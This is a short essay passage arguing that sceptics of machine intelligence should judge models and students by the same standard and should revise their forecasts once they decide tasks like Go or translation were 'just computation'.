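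Sceptics who adopt a new standard for machines should also apply it to people. If a model's wrong answer to a reworded puzzle proves that it never understood the original, then a student who makes the same mistake never understood it either. Sceptics may have a reason to treat the two differently, as with the letters in "strawberry", but they have to explain it.

People who reclassify a task should also revise their forecasts. Someone who decides that Go never needed intelligence has admitted that a task can seem to need intelligence when it doesn't. They should then be less confident that other tasks need it, and expect machines to manage some of them sooner. A lawyer who calls chess, Go and translation "just computation", but expects machines to remain unable to do her own work because it takes real intelligence, needs to explain how she knows that her work needs intelligence when those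 tasks only seemed to.
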